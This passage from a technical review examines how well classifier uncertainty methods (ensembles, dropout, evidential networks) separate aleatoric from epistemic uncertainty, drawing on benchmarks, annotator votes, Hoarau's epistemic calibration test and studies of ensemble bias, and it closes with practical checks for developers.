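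| Method | Letters | Synthetic data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random selection | 93.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary network, margin sampling | 95.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 96.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 95.9 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic uncertainty | 96.2 | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, total uncertainty | 96.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
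| Original evidential network | 17.7 | 60.6 | 62.2 |

They conclude that no method beat margin sampling on the tabular data. This is clearly true of the second-order distributions and credal sets on the synthetic data, where all of them did worse than even an ordinary network with random selection. On the letters, dropout and a few ensemble methods were ahead by at most 0.4 points. The best results on the two tables, 97.1 and 89.3, came from margin sampling with an ordinary network trained on slightly softened labels.

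Total uncertainty was usually a better guide than epistemic uncertainty on the synthetic data, by 7 points for the ensemble and 17 for dropout. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are especially useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where selecting examples by mutual information worked better than selecting them by total entropy. Both results could be right if epistemic uncertainty is a good guide in principle but these networks estimate it badly, a possibility Hofman and colleagues leave open.

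On CIFAR-10 the ensemble led by nearly three points, but mostly because it predicts better. Even with random selection, it matched an ordinary network that used margin sampling. The evidential network's 17.7% on the letters likewise suggests that it failed to learn the task at all, so this result is little evidence of the quality of its spread.

### What annotators' votes can stand for

Data with many labels per input allow a more direct test. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes per photograph, from a pool of 2,571 online workers. If 40 of 51 workers label a photograph a cat and 11 label it a dog, the vote shares of 0.78 and 0.22 estimate the true class probabilities θ. A tester can measure how far the mean prediction is from these shares, or check whether a credal set contains them.

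The votes estimate a single vector for each photograph, so they are not enough to determine the correct Q for it. Johnson and colleagues tested the size of the spread on CIFAR-10H by comparing the reported variance with the actual squared error over many photographs. Higher-order calibration extends this test to the full shape of Q.

The meaning of the votes depends on what the classifier is supposed to predict. Hofman and colleagues treat the annotators as part of the process that generates the data, so the target is the label that a randomly chosen annotator would give. Someone who wants to know which animal was photographed has a different target. Annotators may split between cat and dog because the picture is tiny and blurred, even though the animal was a cat. Doctors may disagree about a scan because none of them has the biopsy result, or agree because they were all taught the same mistake.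 Vote shares therefore mix the ambiguity of the input with the annotators' ignorance.

A vote share near one half has a standard error of about 0.07 with 51 votes and about 0.13 with 15. The larger error matters when interpreting Hofman and colleagues' test on MiceBone, a dataset of microscope images of mouse bone with three classes and about 15 votes per image. They trained ten networks and used all weighted averages of the ten predictions for an image as its credal set. The credal set contained the vote shares for only 3.1% of the test images.

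The networks' predictions did spread too little. For each class, the gap between the lowest and highest of the ten probabilities averaged 0.12, while the mean prediction differed from the vote share by 0.15 on average. But the 3.1% makes the sets look worse than they are. When all the annotators agree, the vote share is exactly 1, and the test allows an error of only 0.005, so networks that all give the right class 0.98 count as a miss. A credal set can also achieve high coverage just by being wide. On a two-class collection of magnetic resonance images, one method covered 83% of the vote shares with intervals averaging 0.67 in width.

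Votes can also test the aleatoric estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues compared each method's uncertainty with the entropy of the annotators' votes on ImageNet. Almost all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the images identically. Many images have the same vote entropy, so the highest achievable correlation is below 1, but how far below is unknown.

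Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 partly synthetic datasets with known posteriors. They can therefore calculate the correct uncertainty exactly, without relying on votes, and compare each method's estimates with it. But performance on such data may not carry over to photographs or medical records, where nobody knows the posterior.

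### Epistemic calibration

In June 2026, Hoarau proposed a test of second-order classifiers that needs only ordinary labels. Suppose there are two classes, and we collect all the inputs for which a model reports the same Q. Let m be the mean of Q and r the share of these inputs that belong to the positive class. The model is epistemically calibrated if r equals m for every Q it reports.

Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to a condition on the variance. If we draw probabilities θ from Q, their average squared distance from r should equal the variance of Q. This sounds like a test of the spread, because it requires the reported variance to match the error of individual draws. But the squared distance splits into two terms:

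E_Q[(θ − r)²] = Var_Q(θ) + (m − r)².

When we subtract the reported variance, only (m − r)² remains. The spread cancels, and the test checks only the mean.

For example, suppose a model reports the same Q for every X-ray in a group, half of which are positive. The model passes whether Q is a point mass at 1/2, Beta(1, 1), or a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, although the variances are 0, 1/12 and 1/4. In general, if we start with a classifier that is calibrated in the ordinary sense and replace each probability with any distribution that has the same mean, the result passes as long as the choice of distribution depends only on the probability.

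The test is still stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model gives probability 1/2 to two equally large groups of patients, with a narrow Q for one group and a wide Q for the other. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second have the disease, the model passes the ordinary test, because half of all the patients have it. Hoarau's test evaluates each group separately, so it detects both errors. But these are errors in the mean, and the test would detect them equally well if the narrow and wide distributions were swapped.

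#### The error measure and its results

Two inputs rarely get exactly the same Q, so Hoarau groups inputs with similar predictions into bins and averages each ensemble model's predictions within each bin. Hoarau then computes the mean squared difference between these averages and the bin's share of positive labels. The bin's error is the absolute difference between that value and the average reported variance. The expected epistemic calibration error is the average of the bins' errors, weighted by bin size.

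Hoarau divided CIFAR-10 into ten tasks, each separating one class from the other nine. The table gives the range of errors over these tasks. DropConnect resembles dropout but switches off individual connections instead of whole units.

| Method | Ordinary calibration error | Epistemic calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 |
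| Deep ensemble | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.03–0.07 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.01–0.02, trucks 0.19 | 0.00, trucks 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 |

Low errors on these tasks are weak evidence that the spread can be trusted. Exactly a tenth of the test photographs belong to each class, so a model that reported the same Q with mean 0.1 for every photograph would have no error, whatever the spread of Q.

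The binning may partly explain why the random forest, an ensemble of 100 decision trees, did worst. Suppose one tree gives half the photographs in a bin a probability of 0 and the other half 0.2, and a second tree does the reverse. If a tenth of each half is positive, the mean prediction of 0.1 is right for every photograph. Both trees average 0.1 over the bin, so the squared difference is zero, but the average reported variance is 0.01. The measure therefore gives an error of 0.01 to a model that is perfectly calibrated by Hoarau's definition.

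This problem disappears as the bins shrink and the data grow, because Hoarau proves that the measure then converges to the true error. But Hoarau used only 100 bins, and each photograph has 100 tree predictions, so photographs in the same bin can differ a lot. Hoarau did not test any evidential networks.

### Errors that all the models share

The error in the mean deserves its own test, because disagreement between models does not reveal it. Suppose the true probability at some input is p, and we retrain a classifier many times on fresh data. The average squared error of its prediction θ̂ is

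E[(θ̂ − p)²] = (E[θ̂] − p)² + Var(θ̂).

The first term is the squared bias, which all the retrained models share, so only the second term, the variance, appears as disagreement between them. Jiménez and colleagues argue that bias is as much a part of epistemic uncertainty as variance, since both come from not knowing p, and that current methods leave bias out.

A classifier's bias can look like aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a patient's true probability of disease is 0.95, but strong weight decay makes every network in an ensemble predict about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across the ensemble. The entropy split gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and less than 0.001 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The true aleatoric uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, and the excess comes from the networks' shared bias.

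Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect in regression, using simulated data from a known curve. In one region the curve bent sharply and the data had almost no noise. A deep ensemble smoothed out the bends and estimated substantial noise there, while its networks' predictions differed little from one another. Each network had learned to predict the size of its own errors, whether they came from noise in the data or from a mistake in the fitted curve.

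Ensembles also miss part of the variance, because all their networks train on the same dataset. To measure the missing part, Jiménez and colleagues approximated the reference distribution with 200 networks, training ten from different starting points on each of 20 fresh datasets. The ensemble's spread was clearly smaller than the reference's. The other methods they tested, including bootstrap ensembles, also produced too little spread.

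Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This is sensible for ensembles but would be unsafe for evidential networks, because a network with a fixed penalty can report far too much spread. In the coin example, the distribution was still 28 times too wide after 10,000 tosses.

### How strongly the two estimates correlate

If aleatoric and epistemic scores rank inputs in nearly the same order, having both adds little information. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to 12 methods and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 12 methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

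Simple arithmetic explains part of this. With two classes, the variance split of a Dirichlet distribution with mean m and concentration S gives

aleatoric = m(1 − m)·S/(S + 1), epistemic = m(1 − m)/(S + 1).

If S is the same for all familiar inputs, both scores are proportional to m(1 − m) and rank the inputs identically. Ensembles have a similar problem. If the networks' raw scores always have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their probabilities is about 0.125 when the mean probability is 0.5 and about 0.024 when it is 0.95. Both estimates therefore rise near the boundary between the classes, even if the networks have learned just as much about those inputs.

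Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates may be justified, because ambiguous images can be rare in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much is unavoidable by correlating the models' epistemic scores with the entropy of annotators' votes, and got at most 0.45. They conclude that the much higher correlations between the two estimates are a fault of the formulas. But 0.45 may be too low, since even the aleatoric estimates correlated at only about 0.4 with the same votes. Noise and ties in the votes probably lower both figures.

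A better test changes one kind of uncertainty at a time. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) proposes two experiments. In the first, reducing the training set should raise the epistemic score as errors increase, without affecting the aleatoric score. In the second, adding wrong labels should raise the aleatoric score without affecting the epistemic score. The aleatoric scores followed the label noise almost perfectly, but each score also changed substantially in the experiment where it should have stayed the same.

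Pretraining can make this worse. Toure and Stephens cite a comparison in which the correlation between epistemic scores and the effect of label noise was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. High correlations also occur outside standard image benchmarks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two estimates reached 0.91 for a Bayesian network.

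Using separate methods for the two estimates can reduce their correlation. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a score for distance from the training features, and the rank correlation fell to 0.15. The distance score performed best in their detection test, but they had tuned it on the same corruptions, and it no longer performed best when the corruptions became one level more severe.

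*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network to predict label ambiguity and reducible error. This greatly lowered the correlation between the two estimates on five datasets with ambiguous labels, without harming the predictions. These approaches do not compute both estimates from a single second-order distribution Q, so their success does not show that such a distribution has the right spread.

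### Checks before using a spread

A developer can save effort by running the cheaper checks first:

1. Work out whether the decision depends on the spread at all. If it needs only the mean prediction, test accuracy and calibration on recent cases and stop there.
2. Check the mean separately for inputs with narrow and wide spreads. This is the useful part of Hoarau's test, and it can reveal errors that all the models share.
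3. Compare the method with an ordinary network's entropy, with margin sampling, or with a distance score, using the real task and data. Results on small benchmarks may not carry over. In Mucsányi and colleagues' study, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differed substantially for nine of 13 tasks.
4. Retrain with half the data, and then with some labels deliberately changed. The epistemic score should respond clearly to the first change and much less to the second.
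5. If the size of the spread matters, get second, independent labels for a random sample of inputs. With two classes, the average product of the two labels' differences from the prediction estimates the squared error, which the reported variance should match. For predictions near 1/2, 400 pairs give it to within about 0.025. That is enough to distinguish a variance of 0.08 from zero, but not one of 0.001.
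6. If second labels are unavailable, retrain on separate parts of the data, as Jiménez and colleagues suggest, and compare the variation in the predictions with the reported spread. This still misses any bias, and each model has less data than the final one. Without either kind of check, use the spread only to rank inputs.
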